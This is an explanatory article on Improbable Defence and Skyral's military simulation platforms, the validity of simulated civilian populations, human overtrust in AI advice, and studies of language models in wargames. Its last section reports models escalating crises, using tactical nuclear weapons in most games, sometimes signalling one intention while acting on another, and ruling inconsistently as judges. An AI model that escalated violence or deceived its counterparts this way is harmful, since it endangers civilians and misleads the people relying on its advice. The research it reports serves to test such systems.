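# Improbable Defence and the debate over AI in military simulation and wargaming

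## What Improbable Defence offered the armed forces

Improbable Defence was the military business of Improbable, a London company that makes technology for multiplayer video games. From 2018 it worked with the UK Ministry of Defence on large computer simulations of real places. These included terrain, power grids and communications networks, and some versions also included the inhabitants. The simulations were meant to let soldiers train and to let commanders and officials test plans before acting on them. Improbable sold the business in 2023. Under its new name, Skyral, the business won a role in a £2 billion British Army contract in July 2026 for collective training, which prepares whole units to fight together.

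The case for such simulations starts with the limits of training grounds. An army can fire blanks on Salisbury Plain and hire actors to play villagers, but it cannot black out a city to see how a few million people respond. Improbable proposed to simulate such events on a computer for training, planning and policy. How much trust the results deserve depends on what the software represents and what its users want from it, so the terms need careful definition.

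### From games to a "single synthetic environment"

Joe Robinson, then chief executive of Improbable's defence business, told the journalist Harry Lye that the company had made tools for game developers since 2012. A multiplayer game is a kind of simulation in which people move through a world with physical rules and cooperate or compete with one another and with characters controlled by software. Improbable's system ran such worlds in the cloud, dividing the work among many machines. Robinson said it became clear during this work that the same design could run large simulations of the real world, and the defence business grew from there. He had spent ten years in the ministry and the Army, and said on a podcast from the defence intelligence publisher Janes that he joined Improbable just as it began to look beyond games. According to the journalist Andrew Tunnicliffe, the company began working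 closely with the ministry in 2018.

A synthetic environment is a computer representation of a place and its systems (terrain, infrastructure, forces, people) in which users train or test plans. The armed forces already had many of these, but Robinson complained in an interview with Military Technology (2022) that they were slow and expensive to develop, could not exchange anything with each other, and could not be adapted as a crisis unfolded. A *single* synthetic environment would join them. Improbable's *Synthetic Environments*, an article that the company paid a trade publisher to run, lists what it would include: land, sea, air, space and cyber, the "information domain", and political, social, diplomatic and economic systems.

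Robinson gave his best example on the Janes podcast. A tank shell hits a broadband hub and the district loses its internet. A building collapses onto a power line and the grid fails. Residents react to losing both services, which changes the problem for the soldiers who fired the shell. The component models are ordinary, since engineers understand how a power grid fails. The benefit comes from connecting the models, which Robinson said "don't need to be super accurate" for this purpose.

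### Neighbouring terms

Salespeople and officials often use "synthetic environment", "wargame" and "digital twin" interchangeably. The *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), from the ministry's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, defines a wargame as a scenario-based model of warfare in which players' decisions shape events and events in turn shape their decisions. It warns readers not to confuse a wargame with a synthetic environment, which may or may not support one. A wargame doesn't need a computer. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months running a game of a war between Germany and France, with his staff as umpires. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days. In the game it took 34 days, by which time France had lost. The result led to new mobilisation plans.

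The handbook also rates wargames as cheap and quick to set up, though they take a lot of decision-makers' time. It rates synthetic environments as very expensive to set up and expensive to run. Improbable's commercial case rested on reducing both of these costs.

A digital twin copies a specific real system. Robinson's examples in Military Technology were a building, a city, a supply chain, a power grid and, more ambitiously, an economy. An operator might use a twin of a communications network to see which sites would lose service if one cable failed. Robinson uses "synthetic environment" to mean a simulated world that brings together many such twins.

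Live-virtual-constructive training mixes real and simulated participants in the same exercise. In Sandia National Laboratories' *LVC (Live-Virtual Constructive)*, live means real people using real equipment in real locations. Virtual, which Sandia calls "simulated", means real people using simulated equipment in a simulated environment. Constructive means that the people are simulated too. Halldale's *British Army Tests Integrated Live Virtual Training* (2026) describes a recent British example, Exercise Pegasus Athena, which used equipment from Elbit Systems UK, not Skyral. More than 300 soldiers took part over three days. Some found targets in one simulator and called in fire through another, and the effects appeared in all the simulators, while real Chinook helicopters moved real guns.

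### Two meanings of "AI agent"

The word "agent" is also ambiguous, and this ambiguity is more serious because it can lead readers to apply evidence about one kind of product to another. In an agent-based model, each simulated person or unit follows its own rules, and the modeller observes what their interactions produce. The civilians in a simulated city are agents of this kind. One might represent a shopkeeper who closes early when the power fails and stays at home when soldiers are on the street. A language-model agent is a large language model given a role, such as national leader or staff adviser, in which it chooses or recommends actions. It takes part in a wargame alongside human players or replaces them.

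Robinson told the journalist Norbert Neumann in 2022 that Improbable's environment could include "a populace of AI agents" that simulated behaviour and political sentiment. Language software would read large amounts of text, such as news and intelligence reports, to inform the agents' behaviour and sentiment. But Robinson did not describe a program that played a president or advised a general, and the interview was published some months before ChatGPT made conversational language models familiar. Experiments in which such models play national leaders therefore test a different technology from the one Improbable was selling at the time.

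### One platform, many suppliers

The company presented itself mainly as the owner of a platform on which other people's simulations would run. In Military Technology, Robinson compared it to Apple's iPhone and App Store, an analogy he called "useful but imprecise". Developers would supply models of power grids, disease or public opinion, users would pick the ones they needed, and Improbable would run the underlying infrastructure. He told Janes that the company did a little modelling itself but could not be expert in everything, and preferred to bring in the best models from industry, universities and the ministry.

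Rob Solly, who had run the defence and security analysis division at the ministry's research laboratory before he joined Improbable in 2021, told Tunnicliffe that the ministry had traditionally bought each synthetic environment separately, from the infrastructure up to the user's screen. This made sense for each project, but over time the ministry had paid several times for the same or very similar content. Building an environment for a specific purpose took years, and Solly wanted to cut that to weeks or even days so that it would be ready in time to inform decisions.

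In *JSP 939 Defence Policy for Modelling & Simulation (M&S) Part 2* (2023), the Ministry of Defence tells project managers to reuse existing models and data by default, and to make any new ones they buy available to the rest of defence. So the firm had correctly identified something its customer wanted. That edition also shows how unsettled the field was, since its sections on digital twins, wargaming and artificial intelligence contain only a promise to fill them in "in due course".

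A company brochure hosted by Microsoft says the platform's openness will help customers avoid "technological lock-in". That is plausible for the models, which a customer could swap, but less obvious for the platform itself, because a ministry that runs all its models on one company's software still depends on that company.

Improbable Defence intended its product for users ranging from soldiers to policymakers. Robinson told Janes that for large numbers of soldiers fighting in one virtual battle, it was "essentially massive Call of Duty for the military". It would also support policy design by running thousands of possible choices and comparing the outcomes. He said the company had digitised the whole military planning process, from the first estimate of a situation to the wargame at the end. Mönch's *Improbable Subcontracts Company for Second Year Development* gives the broadest version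 of the promise, that decision-makers at every level, "from political to tactical", would rehearse policy choices and courses of action and assess the probable consequences with far more confidence than before.

Running thousands of choices takes a lot of computing, and the company described to Neumann a way to reduce it, called "active learning". The standard approach, Monte Carlo, draws many combinations of settings from a fixed distribution, runs the model on all of them and then examines the results. With active learning, the analyst runs the model once and uses the output to choose the next run, so that effort goes to the cases that matter most.

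The firm's spokesmen acknowledged limits to what it offered. Robinson told Military Technology that a synthetic environment "doesn't predict the future" but could reveal likely consequences. Solly said that humans must always have the final say. Robinson also described to Janes a "passport" for every model on the platform, recording its owner, the source of its data and whether it was fit only for training or also for "life and death decision making". He said the firm would want greater certainty about models used for such decisions.

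The company was less consistent about realism. Robinson promised Lye "the most realistic, most sophisticated synthetic environments ever conceived". When Neumann later asked how the company's methods made simulations more realistic, the company said it was "not trying to emulate the world" and that a simulation should be useful for the task at hand. The later position is easier to defend, but it means that nobody can judge the product without knowing the task and how well users then performed it, and the company published little such information. The largest number in its publicity was a forecast from a June 2021 assessment by the accountants Ernst & Young. Military Technology printed an extract, which estimated that a single platform for the ministry would bring indirect benefits of roughly £1 billion to £1.47 billion, from sources such as more frequent synthetic training and better planning.

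### The contracts of 2019 to 2021

The first of the three main British projects was for Strategic Command, which is responsible for integrating the forces' work across land, sea, air, space and cyber. The project, which began in May 2019 according to Halldale's *Improbable Secures Pathfinder Technology Demonstrator Contract with British Army* (2020), was meant to support planning and decisions. In the first twelve months, Improbable and the simulation company CAE built a prototype that covered land, sea and air, and some aspects of space, cyber and information. It linked weather, terrain and infrastructure to social, political and economic models.

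Halldale's *Developing SSE Technology Demonstrator for UK Strategic Command* (2020) reported the award of a second year that November to turn the prototype into a cloud-based planning tool, with military staff working inside the contractor's team. CAE stayed on, and Adarga, a British company whose software extracts events from large collections of text, joined as a subcontractor. The announcement described the first year as a success but gave no price or test results. Shephard Media's *CAE maintains involvement with evolving SSE Technology Demonstrator* noted that the value of CAE's subcontract was also undisclosed. In the Mönch article, Major General Jim Morris, Strategic Command's director of joint warfare, praised the demonstrator for being able to combine inputs from many partners. He was endorsing the architecture, which leaves open whether anyone made a better plan with the tool.

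The second project, for the Army, ran from June 2020 to July 2021. It was a "pathfinder", a trial meant to inform a larger purchase, the Collective Training Transformation Programme. The Army and Improbable were to explore how realistic and how large a synthetic training environment could be, and how well it could work with other systems. Halldale's report of the award gave no value for this project either. Skyral later claimed, in ADS Advance's *Skyral secures further funding* (2025), that its technology had "helped shape the requirements" for the programme. If so, the firm influenced the requirements for work it later won a share of.

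In October 2021 the company won a contract to build a digital twin of the ministry's own communications networks for Defence Digital, which runs the ministry's information technology. Shephard Media's *Improbable gains digital twin contract from UK MoD* says the twin was meant to help staff operate, plan and manage a complicated global infrastructure, and mentions two earlier phases but no price. Army Technology added that the twin would use the platform developed with Strategic Command, which makes it the clearest public case of the reuse that the company had been promising. It was also the least ambitious of the three projects in what it had to represent. A network's owner can measure its traffic and faults every day and correct the twin accordingly, which is not possible with the political sentiment of a foreign city.

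All this work was experimental or technical. Robinson told Janes he was worried that armed forces had grown comfortable with small software projects that failed, but had no dependable way to turn a successful one into a long-term programme. The programme that the Army pathfinder served led to a contract five years after the pathfinder ended.

By then the business had changed owners and taken the name of its platform, Skyral. Ebbutt (2023) reported in *Second chances?* that Skyral had announced contracts worth up to $36 million from the British government and "global enterprise clients". That total does not show how much was for defence. Robinson was still pitching Skyral for operational planning, focusing on how populations behave in confrontations short of open war.

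### The Army Collective Training Service

The large contract, for the Army Collective Training Service (ACTS), went to Omnia Training in July 2026. Omnia is a consortium led by Raytheon UK that also includes Capita, Cervus, Rheinmetall UK and Skyral. The Ministry of Defence's *AI battle lab to prepare British Army for modern warfare* puts the contract at £2 billion over 15 years, with up to 60,000 soldiers training on the system each year. If the Army reached that number every year, the cost would be about £2,200 per soldier per year.

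At the centre is the "Combat Laboratory", a digital platform that combines simulation, live systems and data analysis. It is meant to serve formations of 100 to 50,000 soldiers and let them train anywhere, at any time. Raytheon UK's *Omnia Training secures contract to transform British Army training* (2026) describes it as a blend of live, virtual and constructive training, with full operational capability expected by 2030. The company also expects the contract to double the Army's fighting power within three years and triple it by the end of the decade, while the ministry links it to an ambition to make the Army ten times more lethal by 2035. Neither announcement gives a method for measuring fighting power or lethality, so these figures are better read as aspirations than as terms of the deal.

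Skyral's contract with Raytheon UK is worth £88.6 million, between 4 and 5 per cent of the headline sum, according to Skyral's law firm, Mishcon de Reya (2026). Janes (2026) reported that another company, Calian, has a £159 million agreement to provide specialist collective training services through ACTS.

Skyral is a minor partner financially, but Naomi Hulme, its co-founder and chief executive, wrote in techUK's *The front line has changed. Training must change with it* (2026) that it provides the modelling and simulation platform "at the core of the new system". The platform still simulates civilians. Hulme describes a patrol that comes under fire near a market. The crowd scatters, some people run towards the danger, parents with children move differently from young men, and a few bystanders post the scene on social media. She argues that a live exercise with a few dozen role-players cannot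 produce that behaviour or replay it under changed conditions. Her article does not specify what kind of model controls these civilians, and the ministry's release does not mention them.

ACTS is mainly a training contract, which makes it narrower than what Improbable first proposed. In the release, data and AI are meant "to support better decision-making" by soldiers and their commanders, with no role for the ministers and officials who, in the 2020 account, would rehearse policy choices on the same platform. The two uses require very different things from the software. A simulated crowd that scatters believably can teach a patrol commander to expect panic even if a real crowd would run in another direction, but a planner who relies on the simulation to choose a clear route needs it to predict correctly where the real crowd will go.

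## Whether simulated populations can test military decisions

Improbable's case for testing decisions on simulated populations rests on four premises:

1. Modern threats are too interconnected for separate analyses.
2. Data and models can represent the connections that matter.
3. Comparing many runs shows what each option would cause.
4. Commanders who see the comparison decide better.

This reconstruction draws on the firm's interviews and publicity, where each step appears in some form. A planner choosing between real operations needs all four steps, while a training officer can do without the third.

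IBM's *Navigating complexity* describes a demonstration, built by Improbable and IBM, of how a simulated population could inform a military decision. In its hypothetical scenario, an IBM data service flags a rise in information operations against a senior Taiwanese politician. A commander asks a planner to recommend a course of action that will support positive feeling towards the politician. The planner looks at where sentiment is strongest, then sets up an experiment in Improbable's platform, Skyral, to simulate how news about Taiwan's president spreads under different conditions. The software produces a report on how the news affects different groups. The article reports no comparison between the simulation and the spread of any real story.

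### Threats that cross boundaries

The first premise is the easiest to accept. Robinson told Neumann that economies, institutions and infrastructure now depend on one another so heavily that specialists in one discipline often cannot follow the consequences. *Large Scale Pattern of Life Simulation for Real-Time Applications* (Giannias, Harris and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a scenario set in London. The team came from the simulation company CAE, the British software firm Hadean, Utrecht University and a crowd-modelling company. In the scenario, a cyberattack blacks out much of the city centre during working hours, and people leave stations and offices and fill the pavements. A disinformation campaign, including a faked video of the mayor, then sends angry people towards Trafalgar Square. An electrical engineer could predict the blackout and a police planner could prepare for the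 protest, but neither alone would expect the two crowds to meet.

But the team chose this scenario to exercise its software, not to be realistic. It shows that engineers can connect such models, but not whether real attacks unfold this way. Specialists in one room can also trace the links in a connected threat without a connected simulation, as Grierson's umpires did in 1905. In *Measuring Lethality*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, Reynolds and Watling (2026) warn of the opposite danger, the Bonini paradox, in which a model that reproduces all the complexity of its subject becomes too complicated to help anyone plan.

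Improbable would answer that users pick only the models relevant to their decision. That is sensible, but it requires someone to know beforehand which connections matter, and the simulation was built partly to find those connections. The most helpful evidence would be a set of past crises in which separate analyses missed an effect that a joined model, built without hindsight, found.

### Building a city's inhabitants

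The second premise depends on how engineers make simulated people. The London system illustrates the method by reproducing a pattern of life, the daily movements and activities of a population. Its results don't measure the quality of Improbable's own models.

Giannias and colleagues began with the 2011 census, which divides Greater London's 8.2 million residents among 983 areas of about 8,300 people each. For each area, the software created individuals in the right proportions of age and sex, and the right number of households of each type. It gave each household a random residential address and then assigned people to it. For example, it assigned two adults to each household meant for a couple with dependent children, and later added some of the children who had not yet been placed. It gave each business a random workplace address and a random size within the range in official counts. An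 activity model then moved people between homes, workplaces, schools and shops, while a crowd model steered them around one another. The system updated their positions ten times a second and could show 100,000 people at once.

The resulting population matches the census in its totals, but its details are invented. That may be good enough for estimating how many people are near Trafalgar Square at noon, but it would not be for the Taiwan exercise, because news travels through friendships and loyalties that a census does not record.

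The team rated its own agents on a published nine-point scale, which awards up to three points each for daily activities, social relations and cognition. The agents scored 2 or 3, which counts as "Limited". An agent at the bottom of the scale follows a timetable, avoids obstacles and reacts to whoever is nearest. An agent at the top changes its plans as its needs change, belongs to several overlapping social networks and judges events by its own values. A simulation of political persuasion needs agents much nearer the top.

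Validating a model means checking it against real-world evidence for a stated use. Giannias and colleagues thought anonymised mobile phone locations would be ideal, but privacy law restricts access to them. Public check-ins on social networks covered too few people, too rarely. Another pattern-of-life model had generated a synthetic set of check-ins, but using it would only have compared one model with another. The team instead watched the simulated pedestrians and judged whether they moved as the design intended. This kind of inspection can reveal departures from the design, such as a pedestrian walking through a wall, but not mistakes in the design itself.

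The more recent *Testing, not presuming, adequacy* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard. It cites a 2025 review by Larooij and Törnberg of simulated societies built from language models, which found that modellers mostly adjusted their prompts until the results looked plausible. Shao and colleagues instead tested a simulation of a second-hand luxury market against real sales records. A language model wrote shopping profiles for types of buyer, and a conventional simulation used the profiles to generate purchases. They fitted this simulation to the records in four segments of the market, but in all four the real pattern of buyers and brands lay outside the range that the simulation could produce.

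They then repaired the most obvious fault, in the price level of purchases, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. A further check, using statistics they had kept out of the fitting and the repair, showed that the simulation also misjudged how much buyers differed in the number of brands they bought. They could check simulated shopping against sales records, but a simulation of political feeling in Taiwan would be far harder to test.

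A defender of the second premise can reply that modellers learn what to fix from a failed test, and that some parts of a synthetic environment are already easy to check. For example, a grid operator can compare a simulated power cut with last winter's real ones. That reply seems right, but it supports only the narrower premise that models can represent connections through cables and roads well. Their ability to represent connections through people's beliefs remains unproven. Improbable could have made the Taiwan demonstration persuasive by simulating several past news stories, using only data from before each one broke, and comparing the results with opinion polls for each group.

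### What more runs can reveal

Even if the simulated population is good enough, the planner does not know how many readers will pass a story on or how quickly a correction will reach them. A Monte Carlo analysis would try thousands of combinations of these values, drawn from ranges the analyst sets, and the planner could compare the average and worst results of each option. The strongest argument for the third premise is that human planners rarely think through more than a handful of futures and easily leave out the unlikely bad ones.

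Improbable's alternative, active learning, uses the result of each run to guide the next. The firm told Neumann that the method was most attractive when nobody knows in advance which values should get the most computing effort.

An invented example shows how much this can achieve. A commander has two plans for clearing a market district. Let *p* be the share of civilians who run towards danger, perhaps to find a child. Plan A leads to 10 + 100*p* casualties and plan B to 25 + 20*p*. An analyst looking for the point where the better plan changes can start with *p* at one half and keep halving the interval:

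| Run | *p* | Casualties, plan A | Casualties, plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 60 | 35 | B |
| 2 | 0.25 | 35 | 30 | B |
| 3 | 0.125 | 22.5 | 27.5 | A |
| 4 | 0.1875 | 28.75 | 28.75 | Equal |

Plan A is better when *p* is below 0.1875 and plan B when it is above. Four well-chosen pairs of runs were enough to find this threshold.

Running the simulation more times cannot reveal *p*. If the analyst assumes that *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, plan A averages 20 casualties and plan B 27. If the assumed range is 0.1 to 0.5, plan A averages 40 and plan B 31. A million runs would make either pair of averages very precise, but the recommendation would still depend on the range the analyst chose. Only evidence about real crowds can establish *p*. The defender can fairly answer that the commander has learned from the simulation which fact to look for.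 That is useful, but much less useful than knowing what each plan would cause.

The example also assumes that the two formulas are correct. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters makes it behave like the process it represents. Suppose the noise of plan A draws people towards the fighting, so that *p* is higher under A than under B. No single value of *p* would then be right for both plans, and running the simulation more times would not correct the error.

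Researchers at Improbable have studied this problem. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (Ward, Cannon and colleagues, 2022) examines a technique that trains a neural network on simulated data to estimate which parameter values probably produced the observed results. The title page lists two of the five authors, Patrick Cannon and Sebastian Schmon, as working at Improbable, but does not mention the company's defence business. In earlier studies, the technique worked reliably on data from the simulator itself. When Ward and colleagues used data that the simulator did not quite match, the estimates became misleading and erratic. The paper also cites other 2022 work by Cannon, Ward and Schmon on how the technique's approximation gets worse when real observations look unlike anything in the simulations.

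The mismatch can have a mundane cause. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) applies an epidemic model from Ward and colleagues to data in which 5 per cent of weekend infections appear in Monday's figures instead. A model that does not account for weekends cannot reproduce that pattern properly at any infection rate.

Ward and colleagues proposed a remedy that starts with even odds that the simulator reproduces each summary statistic almost exactly or may get it badly wrong. The method then estimates which is the case for each statistic, which shows modellers where the simulator fails and stops the worst mismatches from distorting everything else. It did well on their artificially mismatched examples. Without a check of this kind, the errors are easy to miss. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*,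 Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) found that estimates from a misspecified model can look legitimate, and they built a way to flag data that fall outside what the simulator produces.

None of these papers is about military simulations, and they don't show whether the defence business used the remedies. Skyral now advertises "explainable, defensible AI" and says its products are not a "black box". Openness helps a customer find errors, but it does not replace evidence. The two casualty formulas above are completely explainable, but an analyst who uses them with the wrong value of *p* will still choose the wrong plan.

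To test the third premise, the Taiwan planner would have to record forecasts before a real information campaign and compare them with what followed. The planner would also need similar districts that the campaign did not reach, since opinion changes for many reasons at once. Few armed forces could run that trial, and running it on another country's voters would raise objections.

### Training and forecasting

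Improbable's general reply to worries about realism was that a simulation should be useful for the task at hand. This is a good answer for some tasks, but it is hard to reconcile with *Rethinking military training* (Hulme, 2025), in which Skyral's chief executive wants forces to predict civilian behaviour "as precisely as they predict enemy movements". She argues that a soldier who can predict how civilians move is better prepared for combat, but also writes that civilians in danger "don't behave predictably". Soldiers can learn to predict real crowds from simulated ones only if the simulated crowds move in similar ways, so a simulation has to be realistic to be useful for this task.

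Hulme's evidence comes from the Army pathfinder. She describes soldiers making technically sound decisions that led to disaster for the simulated civilians, and says the soldiers began to think about crowd movement as well as angles of fire. She gives no figures and no comparison with soldiers who trained differently.

Validating a training simulator means testing the soldiers who trained on it. An army could randomly assign some platoons to practise with simulated civilians and others to train as usual, then put them all through the same live exercise, judged by umpires who do not know how each platoon trained. The platoons that used the simulator might do better even if the simulated crowd was wrong in many details, because their soldiers had learned to check a street before firing. The training could also do harm. If simulated civilians always run away from gunfire, soldiers may learn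 to treat anyone running towards it as a threat.

Validating a simulator for forecasting means testing whether its simulated crowd behaves like a real one, for instance by comparing its prediction of how people would leave a stadium in an emergency with camera footage of a real evacuation. Success in this test does not carry over to tests for other uses, or vice versa.

### The promise to double fighting power

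ACTS is the obvious place to measure the effect of such training. Raytheon UK forecast that the contract would double the Army's fighting power within three years and later triple it, but gave no method of measurement with the forecast. The goals are older than the contract. RUSI's *Head of the Army vows to improve 'lethality' without increasing troop numbers* (2024) records that General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the Army, set them in July 2024. In a speech a year later, the British Army's *RUSI Land Warfare Conference 2025* (2025), he gave the dates as 2027 for doubling and 2030 for tripling. If Raytheon UK's three years began with the award, they end in 2029, two years after Walker's deadline for doubling.

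Walker said that meeting the goal would allow any British force to destroy an enemy at least three times its size, according to the Washington Examiner's *British Army chief outlines new strategy to defeat Russia*. Janes reported a narrower example from him, in which the Army would buy two more attack helicopters as part of a change that raised a mission's capacity from 16 kills to 32. Those figures are the number of targets the aircraft carry enough weapons to destroy, which training does not change.

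Ministers have not supplied a measure either. When asked in Parliament whether doubling was a formal target, the defence minister Luke Pollard (2024) called it an ambition that ministers supported. Six weeks later, Pollard (2025) described it as a principle to guide modernisation, "not tied to specific programmes or procurements". His colleague Maria Eagle (2025) was asked how the ministry would judge the larger goal of a tenfold increase in lethality. She cited faster targeting in exercises and internal models, "including classified simulations". Using those simulations to judge a training contract would be circular if they assume that better-trained units fight better.

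Reynolds and Watling advise against using a single figure, because a combined score hides the part that is failing. They also point out that British doctrine calls "combat power" the physical component of fighting power but does not clearly define it beyond that. They propose four separate measures: whether British platforms can defeat their intended targets, the greatest damage a unit could do, how long a force can keep fighting, and the damage it inflicts for the cost of its munitions. The second measure would suit ACTS best. Analysts could calculate a unit's maximum damage from its weapons, ammunition and speed in finding targets, then measure how close the unit comes to it before and after training.

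### How people treat a computer's advice

The fourth premise is that commanders have to choose between plans anyway, often in a hurry, and a simulated comparison may show them consequences they would have missed. Ignoring a computer can also kill people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and shot it down.

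The main objection is that people may trust the advice too much. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave 135 people a simulated drone mission, which was not a model of real targeting procedures. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, which was random, though participants did not know this. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their judgement in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from an initial 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent, close to chance.

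Future officers did better on a different task. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could usually change the answer. The analysis covered the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could check the answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all these trials, including those in which the advice was correct, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

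Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. Cadets did so in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, though some participants may have been confident in their first answer. The public survey dated from 2022 and the cadet survey from 2025, so West Point's training may not explain the whole difference.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. Officers like these would probably pay attention to the "passport" that Robinson proposed for each model, so its accuracy matters. A little knowledge of AI may not protect them from automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports results from the aircraft task with 9,000 adults. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with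 the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a middling amount and 16 per cent for those with the most.

Familiarity with an adviser does not stop people from being swayed by it either. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then weighed soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. After advice to minimise total deaths, 48 per cent changed their answer, and the proportion was almost the same for robot and human advisers. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians. The cadets seem to have been open to advice in general and not especially deferential to machines.

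These experiments involve quick judgements or a single moral dilemma, so they don't show what happens when a staff spends days comparing simulated plans. Public evidence on real tools is also scarce. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that secrecy makes it hard to assess how mature automated planning systems are. A direct test would give similar planning teams the same problem, let only some of them use the simulation, and have a human opponent fight against every plan. It should include some cases where the simulation is wrong, to see whether the teams notice.

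How analysts present results probably matters too. In the market example, a commander who sees only "plan A, 20 casualties; plan B, 27" would reasonably choose plan A. Analysts could use the same simulation to report that plan A is better only if fewer than about 19 per cent of civilians run towards danger. The commander would then know to ask the intelligence staff how many civilians are likely to do so.

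## How language models behave in wargames

A military staff with a simulated city still needs someone to command the enemy, suggest plans and decide what each move achieves. Researchers have tested large language models in all three jobs. None of these experiments tested a product from Improbable or Skyral.

It is hard to establish whether Skyral itself uses language models. In the techUK article, it calls the platform it supplies to ACTS "AI-enabled", a term that covers many techniques. Skyral has also built a Social Modelling Framework for the Defence and Security Accelerator, a government funder of new technology, to gather and interpret data about populations. That work could involve language models or older methods. There is clearer evidence for Hadean, the British firm that helped build the London simulation. Cranny-Evans reports in *Hadean demonstrates AI-enabled synthetic training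 with human interactions* that the firm used language models to populate a training environment in a British Army trial.

### Playing, advising and judging

A model that plays a side should act as the real opponent might, because a simulated Chinese leadership that wins by doing things Beijing never would is poor preparation for a crisis with Beijing. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) measured how closely models' choices match those of human players. They gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions that students at American universities had received when playing governments and organisations in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of cases in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each menu had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students 17 to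 33 per cent of the time. The students were not ministers, though, and two groups of students might also disagree with each other.

A language model that advises a commander should help them reach a better decision than they would alone. At a minimum, its recommendation should stay the same when someone repeats the question and change when a relevant fact changes. Armed forces are already preparing to use models as advisers. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American programmes such as Thunderforge, which is meant to draft operational plans and wargame them automatically for US commands in the Pacific and Europe. In 90 simulated conflicts, Drinkall also found that the choice of model alone changed the number of strikes on civilian targets almost fourfold, from an average of 0.90 per game for Gemini 2.5 to 3.47 for Llama 3.1.

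A judge should follow the agreed rules, give reasons and rule the same way on the same move. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested consistency on 378 moves from nine games. For each move, the judge set the score the player needed on a 20-sided die. Epstein kept the dice rolls fixed and had two models, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge the moves more than once. When the models could only adjust a number from the rulebook, repeating the judgement changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes. When they set the number freely, it changed 14 to 16 per cent.

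Such changes may barely show in the totals. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, yet the number of successful moves changed by only 8. Individual rulings matter because a conclusion may depend on only a few of them. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15. A judge can also be consistently wrong, and the experiment did not measure which rulings were right.

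### The 2024 studies

The debate about models as players began with two studies. In one, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that each nation chose from 27 actions, including negotiation and nuclear attack. Every model escalated at first, with no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained to give answers that human raters prefer, escalated most. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes, and nuclear attacks were rare.

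Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a wargame about a US-China crisis. According to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed.

### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave newer models much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on those of the Cold War. One had more warheads and better technology, while the other had the larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

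On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and then made two choices: a public signal of what it intended to do and the action itself, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 actions, from complete surrender (−95) through a return to pre-crisis positions (0) to strategic nuclear war (1000). The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers. The most important levels for the results are these:

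| Level | Action |
|---|---|
| 175 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| 450 | Make a tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Make several tactical nuclear strikes |
| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike and give a final warning |
| 1000 | Attack the capital and population centres |

The side that chose the higher level generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side with more territory won.

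GPT-5.2 changed most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. The median of its highest level in each game rose from 175 to 900. Against other models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. Claude's median stayed around 850 in both conditions. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. No model chose any of the eight actions below zero, not even a symbolic concession.

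Random accidents made some outcomes more extreme than the models' choices. When a model chose a nuclear action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of raising it by one to three steps, to simulate a miscommunication or technical failure. The opponent saw the result but did not know it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached 1000 twice, but it had chosen 950 in one game and 725 in the other. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of strategic nuclear war. The accidents do not explain GPT-5.2's jump, though. Using the levels it chose in those two games, Payne's figures still give a median of about 790, compared with 900 when the accidents are included.

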